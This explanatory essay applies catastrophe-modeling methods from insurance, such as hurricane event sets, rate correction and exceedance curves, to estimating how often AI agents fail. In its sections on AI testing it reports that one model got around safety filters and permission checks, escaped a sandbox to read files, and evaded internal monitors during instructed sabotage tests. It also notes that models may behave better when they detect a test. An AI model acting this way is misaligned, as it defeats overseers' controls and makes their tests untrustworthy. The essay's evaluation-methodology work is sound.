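# Building stress-test scenarios for AI agents with the methods of catastrophe modeling

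## The problem of testing for rare disasters, in insurance and in AI

Catastrophe modeling, a standard practice in property insurance, estimates losses from disasters that have happened rarely or not at all. A modeling firm simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, earthquakes or attacks, estimates how often each would occur per year, and calculates what each would cost a given insurer. Insurers adopted the method because their own claims records are a poor guide to losses in the worst years.

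People who test AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. The most harmful failures may be too rare for a test of ordinary size to find. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) called on catastrophe modeling firms to start modeling AI catastrophes. The group includes insurers, a risk modeler and staff of AI companies, though Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from a market in AI insurance.

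### Why the worst outcomes are missing from the data

The arithmetic is the same in both fields. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each independent trial, where a trial is a year for an insurer and a test run for an AI developer. The chance of seeing no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A hurricane with a 1% yearly chance will therefore be absent from a 30-year claims record about 74% of the time. Even a thousand clean test runs don't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would still produce them about one time in twenty.

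Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of OpenAI's models, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of containing such a failure, while a billion conversations would contain about a hundred.

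An insurer's record also goes out of date. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark 1986) cited estimates above $30 billion for a repeat, because the city and its surroundings had grown so much. Adjusting old claims for inflation does not account for this growth. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that a model fitted to past AI losses will always lag behind the agents in use, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

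### How insurers came to simulate disasters

Insurers long controlled catastrophe risk by marking each insured building with a pin on a map, according to Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modeling firm AIR Worldwide. The pins helped them avoid insuring too many buildings that a single fire, or later a single windstorm, could destroy. The practice was slow, and it largely lapsed in the 1960s and 1970s, when there were few big losses. Many companies then relied on their own limited claims history. Meanwhile, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990.

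Karen Clark, who founded AIR in 1987, proposed simulating the storms themselves. Records of where hurricanes landed and how strong they were remain useful after claims data are out of date, if weather probabilities are stable, as Clark explicitly assumed. Clark's program used 86 years of storm data to generate 2,000 years of hurricanes and ran them against current property values. Five years after its founding, AIR had only about 30 clients.

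On August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck Homestead, Florida, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami. Within hours, AIR told its clients that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The previous record was $4 billion, from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. In Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022), Clark recalled a client who bet five pounds that losses from Andrew would not pass $6 billion. Insured losses eventually reached about $15.5 billion. At least 11 insurers became insolvent, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives a wider count of 16 or more failures in 1992 and 1993.

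Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued that the loss should not have surprised insurers. Clark rated Andrew a Category 4 storm, with maximum winds nearly identical to Hugo's. But Andrew hit a county with more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo had landed. The National Hurricane Center later raised Andrew to Category 5, the top of the scale, making it one of only four hurricanes known to have struck the continental United States at that strength since 1900. According to Churney and Ma, AIR's simulated storms already included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion.

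The episode made the reputation of catastrophe models, but it was narrower evidence than it seemed. AIR ran a storm that was already happening through its program, so the estimate tested the steps from wind to loss. A single storm could not test the yearly rates.

### The parts of a catastrophe model

Modelers start with a list of simulated disasters, called an event set or event catalog. A hurricane's entry includes its landfall point, its peak wind speed and the radius of its strongest winds, according to *Catastrophe Risk*, a handbook chapter for actuaries (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025). A terrorist attack's entry could give the location and the type and size of the bomb. Every entry has a yearly rate, which modelers estimate statistically where the record is long enough, and from scientific studies and expert opinion where it is not. A large event set has tens of thousands of entries,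 according to *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from Verisk, which now owns AIR.

Formulas then give each event's local intensity, meaning its strength at each place it reaches. This is the wind speed or storm surge height for a hurricane, and the degree of ground shaking for an earthquake.

The insurer supplies the exposure data, which describe what it insures and the location, construction and value of each property. Bad exposure data can make even a good model's output unreliable. Clark told Insurance Journal that in 1992 "people weren't tabulating property values."

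A damage function converts a hazard's intensity at a place into the expected damage to a building there, as a share of its replacement cost. The same wind can do very different damage to two similar houses, so modelers estimate the spread of damage as well as the average.

Last come the insurance terms, such as deductibles, limits and reinsurance, which determine how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

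The main output of a catastrophe model is an exceedance probability curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the chance that a loss at least that large occurs in a year. Insurers in the United States pay particular attention to the "100-year loss", the amount that losses have a 1% chance of exceeding in a given year. Clark's 1986 example shows why an average or a recent run of claims can't replace the curve. In the safest of eight zones in Louisiana, about $33 million of insured property had no hurricane loss in at least nine out of ten simulated years, but the 100-year loss was more than $770,000. A company that looked only at its last few years of claims in that zone would probably have concluded that hurricanes cost it nothing.

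### AI agents and how developers test them

Trout and colleagues describe AI agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans, and take consequential actions with little or no human oversight. This ability to act without oversight makes their risks different from a chatbot's. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that misreads its instructions may delete files or send a payment before anyone reviews the decision.

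Before release, developers mostly test agents with a mixture of benchmarks, red-teaming and simulated environments. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, such as fixing software bugs or operating a desktop computer. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke harmful behavior. A common method is prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the agent will read. A simulated environment imitates a workplace or a website so that the agent can act without affecting anything real.

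Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports tests of all these kinds, along with an automated audit of the model's behavior. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes similar tests. OpenAI replayed attacks that had worked on earlier models, and watched for unauthorized transactions and data loss in realistic browsing and office settings. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model.

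Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates nearly all such tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a detector built from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in a test than in real use.

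### A list of test cases and an event set

Many agent tests are collections of bad situations that somebody thought of and built. Suppose a red team writes 200 alarming cases and an agent fails 6 of them, a failure rate of 3%. If the team adds 100 easy cases and the agent passes them all, the rate drops to 2%, although the agent hasn't changed. Because the rate depends on which cases are on the list, a company can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect in a year of real use.

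Each entry in an event set represents all the disasters roughly like it, and its rate is their combined rate. If a modeler splits one simulated storm into two variants, the modeler has to divide the rate between them so that the total stays the same. An insurer can therefore add up the rates of all the events that would cost it more than, say, $1 billion and treat the sum as the yearly frequency of such losses.

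The sum is right only if the event set covers, at least roughly, every way of losing that much. Real event sets fall short. Clark and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that earthquake models for some regions leave out tsunamis. A missing peril makes an event set wrong, and its users can be asked to correct for the gap. Nobody claims that a test list is complete, so a missing case makes it shorter but not wrong.

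OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks is somewhere in between. Its cases come from the work that an agent does inside the company, so the number of flags gives some information about how often the agent misbehaves. But the simulation is still far from an event set, because it misses failures that arise only in situations outside its sample, and a flag for misbehavior is not an estimate of loss.

Insurers use lists too. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, requires its syndicates to report every year what they would lose in each of a set of "Realistic Disaster Scenarios". Churney and Ma argue that planning around a few chosen disasters makes a company overlook others that could cost as much or more, and that before Hurricane Andrew insurers lacked an account of how often events of each size occur. AIR sold the alternative, so it had an interest in making this argument. The argument still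 seems right for lists used to measure risk, but lists work well for other purposes.

### Three uses of a scenario

One such job is finding a failure. A single success is enough, and the tester may use any trick that makes success more likely. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. That one observation established that the model could do this. But because a red team is free to search wherever trouble seems likely, its success rate is useless for estimating how often failures occur.

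A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This result is more reassuring the harder the testers looked and the more they resembled real attackers, but it does not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

Scenarios have to meet much stricter requirements when they are used to estimate how often a failure happens. The tester has to sample them in the same proportions as in real use, or know how far the sample departs from those proportions and correct for it. Even a vivid, plausible and severe scenario can't inform the estimate unless the tester knows how common it is.

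To check whether safeguards would hold, testers suppose that the failure has already begun. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks and found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. This result is some evidence of how well the monitors work, but very little evidence of how often Astra would attempt sabotage without being told to. OpenAI has to judge that from other tests.

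Insurers run the same kind of check when they simulate Hurricane Andrew on its original track over today's Florida. Insurance Journal reports that the major modeling firms now estimate insured losses of $70 billion to $100 billion, and more than $200 billion if the storm made landfall 50 miles further north and hit Miami directly. A company can use those figures to work out whether it would survive, and the answer is the same whether the storm comes once in 30 years or once in 300. The rate matters only when the company decides how much to spend on protection.

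Event sets were built to estimate how often disasters occur, and single events from them are also used to test an insurer's capital. They are less obviously suited to discovering something new, since a hurricane model contains only the kinds of hurricane that its makers knew how to describe. Much of the work on AI agents is still discovery, and there is no counterpart to Clark's 86 years of storm data from which to derive rates. Which of these three uses can the insurers' method serve for AI agents?

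## How a catastrophe model builds its event set

Commercial modeling firms keep most of their code private, but several research groups have released hurricane models that anyone can inspect. *Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM* (Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the simplest. STORM uses 38 years of recorded storms to generate 10,000 years of simulated ones, and researchers still use its output. For example, *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026) uses it to study a policy that pays out when a hurricane of Category 2 or stronger passes within 50 km of a building in central Florida.

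### From 38 recorded years to 10,000 simulated years

About 90 tropical cyclones (the group that includes hurricanes and typhoons) form around the world each year, and on average 16 of them reach land at hurricane strength, with winds above 33 meters per second. Each landfall usually affects less than 500 km of coast. Reliable global records start only in 1980, so many stretches of coast that a hurricane could hit have no landfall on record.

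STORM uses storms from 1980 to 2018 recorded in IBTrACS, a global archive of storm positions, winds and pressures. It takes sea temperatures and background air pressures from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

For each simulated year, STORM first draws a number of storms from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate:

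$$P(N=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The only number to estimate is $\lambda$, the average yearly count, which is 10.8 in the North Atlantic record. With that value, about 12% of simulated years have exactly 10 storms, and roughly 80 of the 10,000 have 20 or more. The formula also fixes the standard deviation of the yearly count at the square root of $\lambda$, or about 3.3. The recorded counts have a standard deviation of 3.9, so STORM probably produces too few very quiet and very busy seasons.

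Each storm then gets a month and a place of origin. STORM picks the month in proportion to how often storms formed in each one. The modelers counted recorded origins in boxes of 5° by 5°, smoothed the counts onto a finer grid, and used the results as weights for picking the place. Because of the smoothing, a simulated storm can form at a spot where none has formed before, as long as some formed nearby.

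From there the storm moves in three-hour steps. The equation for its longitude, $\xi$, is autoregressive, which means that each step depends on the one before:

$$\Delta \xi_t = a_0 + a_1\,\Delta \xi_{t-1}, \qquad \xi_t = \xi_{t-1} + \Delta \xi_t + \varepsilon$$

The first part predicts how far the storm will move east or west, given how far it moved in the previous three hours. Bloemendaal and colleagues fitted $a_0$ and $a_1$ to the recorded movements, separately for each 5° band of latitude in each ocean basin. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a random residual whose distribution comes from the fitted equation's errors on real storms. The equation for latitude is similar but has one more term, which depends on the storm's distance from the equator.

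The residuals add up over a storm's life, so two simulated storms that start at the same point can end up on different coasts. A simulated storm can also combine features that recorded storms have only had separately. It might start where one real storm started, turn north as others have at that latitude, and reach a town that no recorded storm has hit. In a 1,000-year run, the simulated tracks cover every stretch of coast where tropical cyclones occur.

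### How strong a simulated storm can get

The lower the air pressure at a storm's center, the stronger its winds. STORM simulates the central pressure $P$ and converts it to a maximum wind speed $V$ with the formula

$$V = a\,(P_{env} - P)^b$$

where $P_{env}$ is the normal pressure of the surroundings. The modelers fitted $a$ and $b$ to recorded pairs of wind and pressure, for each month and basin.

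Changes in pressure follow another autoregressive equation, which has an extra term to stop storms from growing impossibly strong:

$$\Delta P_t = c_0 + c_1\,\Delta P_{t-1} + c_2\,e^{-c_3 X}, \qquad X = \max(0,\ P_t - \mathrm{MPI})$$

Here MPI, the maximum potential intensity, is the lowest central pressure that a storm could in theory reach at that place and time of year. While the pressure is far above this limit, $X$ is large and the extra term is close to zero. As the storm approaches the limit, the term grows toward $c_2$, which is positive, so the pressure tends to rise and the storm tends to weaken. The coefficients come from recorded pressure changes in each month and 5° box. STORM also adds a random residual and keeps each change between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded changes. As written, the equation makes pressures below the limit unlikely but not impossible.

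The ceiling has a physical basis, since a tropical cyclone gets its energy from warm water and the temperature of the sea limits how much is available. But STORM's version of it is partly statistical. Bloemendaal and colleagues sorted recorded storms by the temperature of the water beneath them, took the largest pressure drop at each temperature, and fitted a curve through those maxima:

$$P_{env} - P = A + B\,e^{C(SST - 30)}$$

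where $SST$ is the sea-surface temperature in degrees Celsius. They used theoretical calculations only as a backstop, to keep the fitted limit from allowing unrealistically low pressures. If no storm over water of a given temperature came near its true limit between 1980 and 2018, STORM's ceiling at that temperature could be too low.

The IRIS model relies more on theory. Sparks and Toumi (2024), in *The Imperial College Storm Model (IRIS) Dataset*, used it to turn 42 years of recorded storms into 10,000 years of simulated ones. They calculated the highest possible wind speed at each place from sea temperature, surface pressure, and the temperature and humidity of the air above. When they divided each real storm's peak wind by this limit, the ratios were spread almost evenly, so IRIS draws a ratio at random between 0.4 and 1.0 and multiplies it by the local limit. Where the limit is 80 meters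 per second, one in six simulated storms that peak there will have winds above 72, even if no recorded storm has come close. This is new information about extremes, but it depends on the theory being right and on the ratios being evenly spread in places with few storms.

IRIS starts each storm at its peak and simulates only the weakening, which avoids errors from the earlier stages. STORM has to simulate the whole life of a storm. Once the eye has been over land for nine hours, it switches to a formula for decay that the meteorologists John Kaplan and Mark DeMaria had published earlier:

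$$V(t) = V_b + (R\,V_0 - V_b)\,e^{-\alpha t} - C$$

$V_0$ is the wind speed at landfall and $t$ is the number of hours since then. The constants are $R = 0.9$, $V_b = 26.7$ knots and $\alpha = 0.095$ per hour, and $C$ is a correction for the distance inland. Without that correction, winds of 100 knots at landfall weaken to about 47 knots after 12 hours.

The record had too little data on some storm characteristics to fit them separately for each ocean basin. For the radius of the strongest winds, the modelers pooled storms worldwide, which made the average radius in the North Atlantic about 19 km too small.

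STORM's event set for the North Atlantic has about 109,000 storms. Each stands for one occurrence in 10,000 years, so its yearly rate is 0.0001. The rates follow from the equations and the yearly average of 10.8 storms, so nobody has to judge how likely a particular storm is.

### Tying storms to their surroundings

STORM uses little information about the weather around a storm, whereas the Columbia Hazard model (CHAZ) uses it at every stage. *Global coastal wind hazard maps from the CHAZ tropical cyclone model* (Meiler, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset made with CHAZ.

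CHAZ starts storms at random, but more often where an index shows that conditions favor storm formation. Each storm is then carried by large-scale winds, which CHAZ simulates by adding random variation to the monthly averages to represent shorter-term weather. A storm's intensity follows an autoregressive equation with a random term, as in STORM, but the equation also includes potential intensity, humidity at middle heights, and wind shear (the difference in wind between lower and higher levels).

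Because of these links, CHAZ can simulate storms in a climate that has no storm record yet. Meiler and colleagues ran it with output from six climate models for the middle and end of this century, and with ERA5 data for 1981 to 2019. For the ERA5 period, they simulated storm origins and tracks ten times, with 40 versions of the intensities each time. This gave 400 versions of the same 39 years, or 15,600 simulated years.

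#### Correcting the rates

CHAZ doesn't produce the right number of storms by itself, so the modelers rescale the rates. Suppose that a run of $Y$ simulated years contains $N$ storms in some basin. The simulated frequency is $f_{sim} = N/Y$, and the correction factor is the observed frequency divided by the simulated one:

$$c = \frac{f_{obs}}{f_{sim}}, \qquad w = \frac{c}{Y} = \frac{f_{obs}}{N}$$

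Every storm in that basin gets the yearly rate $w$. For example, if a 1,000-year run had 20,000 Atlantic storms, the simulated frequency would be 20 a year, compared with an observed 10.8. The correction factor would be 10.8/20 = 0.54, so each storm's rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.00054, and the rates would add up to the observed 10.8 a year.

The modelers took the observed frequencies from the paper on STORM. The two models build storms very differently, but their overall rates come from the same 38 years of observations, so any error in those observations would affect both.

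In runs of the future, each storm gets the same rate as a storm in the present-day run, so a climate that produces 10% more storms has a total rate 10% higher. The correction is a single number for a whole ocean basin, so it wouldn't fix the imbalance if CHAZ sent too many storms to Florida and too few to Texas. Meiler and colleagues call the correction rather limited and say that some users might want more.

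#### Two ways to measure humidity

Moist air helps storms form, so the index of favorable conditions needs a measure of humidity. CHAZ has two versions of the index. One uses the ratio of the water vapor in the air to the most the air could hold, and the other uses the difference between the two amounts.

If the air holds 14 units of water vapor and could hold 20, the ratio is 70% and the shortfall is 6 units. In a warmer climate, the air might hold 15.4 units and be able to hold 22, which keeps the ratio at 70% but increases the shortfall to 6.6. In simulations of a warmer world, the index based on the ratio typically rises, giving more storms, while the index based on the shortfall typically falls, giving fewer. In parts of Southeast Asia, the shortfall version more than doubles the average time between hurricane-strength winds by the end of the century.

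The two versions behave alike in the present climate, so the record is little help in choosing between them, and the question isn't settled in theory either. Meiler and colleagues publish both sets of maps and advise users to treat them as bounds rather than average them. The choice between the versions is about the model's structure and has a large effect on the results, and running more simulations can't resolve it.

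### An exceedance curve by hand

Once every event has a rate and a loss, an exceedance probability curve takes only sorting and addition. Here is an event set with four events, with losses in millions of dollars:

| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Rate of losses at least this large | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.035 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 67 |
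| 300 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The average annual loss is found by multiplying each event's rate by its loss and adding the results. Here it is 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = $4.2 million, so an insurer would need to collect that much each year just to cover its losses in the long run.

To build the curve, the modeler adds up the event rates, starting with the largest loss. Losses of 300 or more come from two events, with a combined rate of 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005 a year. The return period is one divided by that rate, or 200 years. Losses of 100 or more have a combined rate of 0.015 a year and a return period of about 67 years.

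A return period is an average, so a 200-year loss can happen twice in a decade. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one loss of a given size or larger in a year is $1 - e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the combined rate of the events that cause such losses. For losses of 100 or more this gives 1.49%, almost the same as the rate. The two numbers differ noticeably only for frequent events. The curve describes single events, so two losses of 50 in a year don't count as a loss of 100. Insurers draw a separate curve for the total loss in a year.

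The two largest events account for more than half of the average annual loss (2.2 out of 4.2), but there is an 86% chance that neither happens in a given 30-year period. A typical 30-year claims record would therefore show an average annual loss of about 2, less than half the true figure.

Errors in the smallest rate also change the results a lot. If the rate of the worst event were 0.003 instead of 0.001, the average annual loss would be 6.2 instead of 4.2, and the return period of a loss of 300 or more would drop from 200 years to 143. Thirty years of claims would usually look the same under either rate.

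Meiler and colleagues do the same addition at each point on their maps, using wind speeds instead of losses. For return periods longer than the event set can support, they use the highest simulated value. No loss in the table has a return period above 1,000 years, so under this rule the 2,000-year loss would be the highest loss in the table, which is 1,000. They give any value above the highest an infinite return period, which treats it as impossible.

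They describe the rule as conservative because it avoids implausibly high winds in places with few simulated storms. An insurer might call it the opposite, since it can only understate the worst case. This can happen well within the range of the maps, which go up to a return period of 1,000 years. Each climate-model run covers 80 versions of a 20-year period, or 1,600 simulated years, so unless the rate correction is large, the 1,000-year wind at a given place depends on the one or two strongest storms to have passed it.

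### What the extra years add

A 10,000-year simulation is closer to 10,000 versions of next year than to a long historical record. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, a guide from an open-source catastrophe modeling project, describes the aim as simulating 10,000 years of activity under current conditions, not recreating the last 10,000 years.

Bloemendaal and colleagues similarly warn that STORM's simulated years all have the average climate of 1980 to 2018, so they leave out climate change and slow swings over several decades. The assumption that the process producing the events stays the same over the period studied is called stationarity.

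Simulating more years reduces one kind of error, which is sampling error. Suppose that under the model's equations a certain kind of landfall happens once in 100 years. A 10,000-year simulation will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10, so the estimated rate will typically be off by about 10%. With 100,000 years, the error falls to about 3%. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Understanding Uncertainty* makes this point about Verisk's own event sets and notes that this variability would disappear with ever larger samples.

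Simulating a million years would reproduce the estimated storm rates very precisely, but it would not reduce the error that comes from the short record. STORM's Atlantic average of 10.8 storms a year is based on 410 storms, so its standard error is about 5%. For a kind of storm that appears only four times in the record, estimating the rate by counting would give a standard error of about 50%.

In one analysis in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate thousands of years of rainfall from an 18-year record. They say that the simulated years do not extend those 18 years of observation. They say the same of their own AI-generated storms, which users should count "as scenarios rather than years of record."

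The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2011) reported that, for losses with return periods of 100 years or more, the remaining uncertainty amounts to multiples of the estimate.

A catastrophe model can't produce simulated storms worse than any on record simply by counting past events. *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* gives an example in which a Poisson rate is estimated from 11 years without a Category 5 hurricane. The paper rejects the resulting rate of zero because it would mean that such hurricanes had become impossible.

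Some of the new information comes from physics. IRIS uses the theoretical maximum strength of storms at a given place, so it can simulate storms there that are stronger than any recorded. Other information comes from records of other places. STORM, for example, pools storm sizes from every ocean.

The rest comes from assumptions about how a storm works. In STORM, a storm's next movement depends only on its last movement, its position and random variation. If that is roughly true, the modelers don't need a record of landfalls at a particular town. The 410 Atlantic storms contain thousands of three-hour movements, and every movement through the surrounding region helps to estimate the chance that a storm will reach the town. But the assumption could be wrong. For example, STORM's track equation doesn't include a storm's strength, so if strong storms move differently from weak ones, the simulation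 will give wrong rates for the worst landfalls, however many years it covers.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A tester who generates 10,000 variations on 38 recorded incidents still has only the information in those 38 incidents, plus whatever the method of generating variations adds. The method could add a lot if it includes a well-supported theory of how agents fail, but merely rewording the incidents adds almost nothing about how often failures happen.

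### Letting AI weather models generate the storms

AI weather models might add a different kind of structure, learned from data. These neural networks learn from decades of past weather to predict the next few days, and they run far faster than physics-based models. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, September 2026) proposed using them to produce event sets, under the name TAISE. Gao estimates, partly from industry experience, that building an event set in the usual way costs $5 million or more in many cases.

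A weather model makes a 10-day global forecast, and the last day of that forecast becomes the starting point of the next one. After a few weeks the result no longer predicts real weather, but it can still be realistic, and storms appear in it without anyone specifying where or how often. Storms in different regions also arise from the same global weather. STORM instead simulates each ocean basin separately, so a busy Atlantic season has no connection with the Pacific season.

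To test feasibility, Gao ran Nvidia's FourCastNet model for 1,825 rounds, or 50 simulated years. A detection program found 2,157 cyclones over and around North America, including ordinary winter storms and tropical cyclones. The run took 65 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $130. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 years would cost about $5,000 to $26,000 depending on the hardware, excluding storage, calibration and checks.

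The simulated cyclones were too weak. Gao attributes this to ERA5, the data FourCastNet was trained on, which smooths out the most extreme winds. A later stage, not yet tested, would correct this using extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample), historical observations and insurance records. The worst storms in the event set would therefore get their strengths and frequencies largely from the same short record that other modelers use. So far, TAISE provides evidence that AI can generate a lot of weather with little computing, but little evidence about rare losses.

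Such models may also be unable to produce storms stronger than those in their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with an earlier version of FourCastNet. They removed all periods with tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above from the training data, then had the model forecast 20 real Category 5 storms. It failed to forecast their strength, and even when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A version trained with the same amount of data removed at random did fairly well, so the failure was caused by the missing storms and not the smaller dataset.

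When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai had almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as the training data contained for that area, and two AI models forecast the storm well five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, concluded that these models had also probably learned from similar storms in other regions, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. Using data from other regions is valuable, and STORM's modelers did it by hand when they pooled storm sizes, but it can't help with a storm stronger than any similar storm in the world's record.

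*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for heat, cold and wind. The AI models tested did worse than a leading physics-based model. They predicted too few records and underestimated the records' size, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme local value in the training data.

Newer AI models have improved on some of this. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google DeepMind's FGN model gave better position forecasts than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 tropical cyclones they compared from 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model trained on both general weather data and a database of historical cyclones. Its intensity forecasts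 beat those of leading operational models, so the weak winds in Gao's run may be fixable. But this model forecasts storms up to 15 days ahead, and a good forecast of a storm that has already formed doesn't establish how often such storms form.

Other researchers use AI to search for particular disasters. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the weather at the start of the storm until, in a weather model, it headed toward the U.S. East Coast on a path like Hurricane Sandy's. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) works backward from a chosen disaster, generating 1,000 weather sequences that all end in it, though some may be physically unrealistic. Both methods can supply disasters for testing a city's defenses, but neither by itself gives the yearly rate of those disasters.

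## How event sets are checked against the record

A 10,000-year simulation can look convincing even when its rates are wrong, so modelers check event sets in several ways. The weakest check is whether the simulation reproduces the data used to build it. Better checks include predicting data kept out of the fitting, replaying past disasters, and comparing models that different groups built. The strongest check is to wait for a new disaster and compare the modeled losses with what insurers pay. All of these work better for common events than for the rare ones that insurers most want to know about.

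### Reproducing the data behind the model

Bloemendaal and colleagues compared STORM with the same 38 years of storms they had built it from:

| Worldwide average | Observed | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Storms forming per year | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Maximum wind of a storm (m/s) | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Landfalls per year | 38.6 | 32.2 |
| Central pressure at landfall (hPa) | 979.9 | 974.1 |

The close match in the first row was almost guaranteed, because the average yearly count is an input to STORM. The number of landfalls is more informative because the modelers didn't fit it directly. It depends on whether the simulated origins and movements are realistic in combination. STORM produces 17% too few landfalls worldwide and 27% too few in the North Atlantic.

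STORM still met the modelers' criterion that its averages be within one standard deviation of the observed ones. The modelers ran no significance tests because the two datasets depend on each other. But the criterion is lax, because the standard deviation of 8.1 landfalls describes how much the count varies from year to year, and an average over 38 years is much more certain than a single year's count. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average is $8.1/\sqrt{38}$, or about 1.3. STORM's shortfall of 6.4 landfalls is almost five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

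The IRIS model does better on landfalls. Sparks and Toumi report 21.3 simulated landfalls a year against 20.4 observed, counting only storms that reach hurricane strength at some point. The average wind at landfall is 40.7 meters per second in IRIS and 39.4 in the record. Some regional errors are larger. In the North Atlantic, the simulated average is 43.6 and the observed average is 37.9.

Sparks and Toumi also ran a test that is closer to what insurers need. They split their 10,000 simulated years into 238 blocks of 42 years, each as long as the real record, and calculated return periods for strong winds near 18 places. If IRIS is right, the real record should resemble a typical block. It mostly did, though the observed winds were toward the high end of the simulated range in Honolulu and toward the low end in New Orleans.

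This is a fairer test than comparing averages because it allows for how much a 42-year record can vary by chance. But the blocks vary a lot, so a model with quite different rates for the worst storms could also have passed.

### Predicting data kept out of the fitting

A modeler can fit a model to part of the record and test it on the rest to detect whether the model was tuned to chance features of one period. The choice of what to leave out matters, as it did when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from an AI weather model's training data.

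Sparks and Toumi similarly reran IRIS without some of the major storms in its input. They say the results changed little at regional and sub-regional scales, but they don't show the results of those reruns. If they're right, IRIS doesn't depend heavily on a handful of storms, which is reassuring but isn't evidence that its rates are correct.

Held-out data usually contains no rare events to predict. If a modeler splits 38 years of data in half, there is an 83% chance that a storm with a 100-year return period won't appear in the half used for testing.

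### How little a short record can rule out

Suppose that a stretch of coast had two severe storms in 38 years. The obvious estimate of the yearly rate is 2/38, or about 0.053. To find a 95% interval, let $m$ be the expected number of storms in 38 years, and assume that the count follows a Poisson distribution. The lower limit is the value of $m$ at which two or more storms would have only a 2.5% chance:

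$$1-e^{-m}(1+m)=0.025, \qquad m\approx 0.242$$

The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer storms would have a 2.5% chance:

$$e^{-m}\left(1+m+\frac{m^2}{2}\right)=0.025, \qquad m\approx 7.22$$

Dividing by 38 gives yearly rates of about 0.006 and 0.19, so the record is compatible with anything from one storm every 157 years to one every 5 years.

If there were no events in $n$ trials, the upper 95% bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$ this is about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $3/n$. After 38 years without an event, the bound is still about 0.079 per year, or one event every 13 years. It would take about 600 years without an event to show, at the same confidence level, that events are rarer than once in 200 years. The same formula applies to test runs of an AI agent that produce no failures, though a tester can pay for more runs instead of waiting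 years for more data, as an insurer must.

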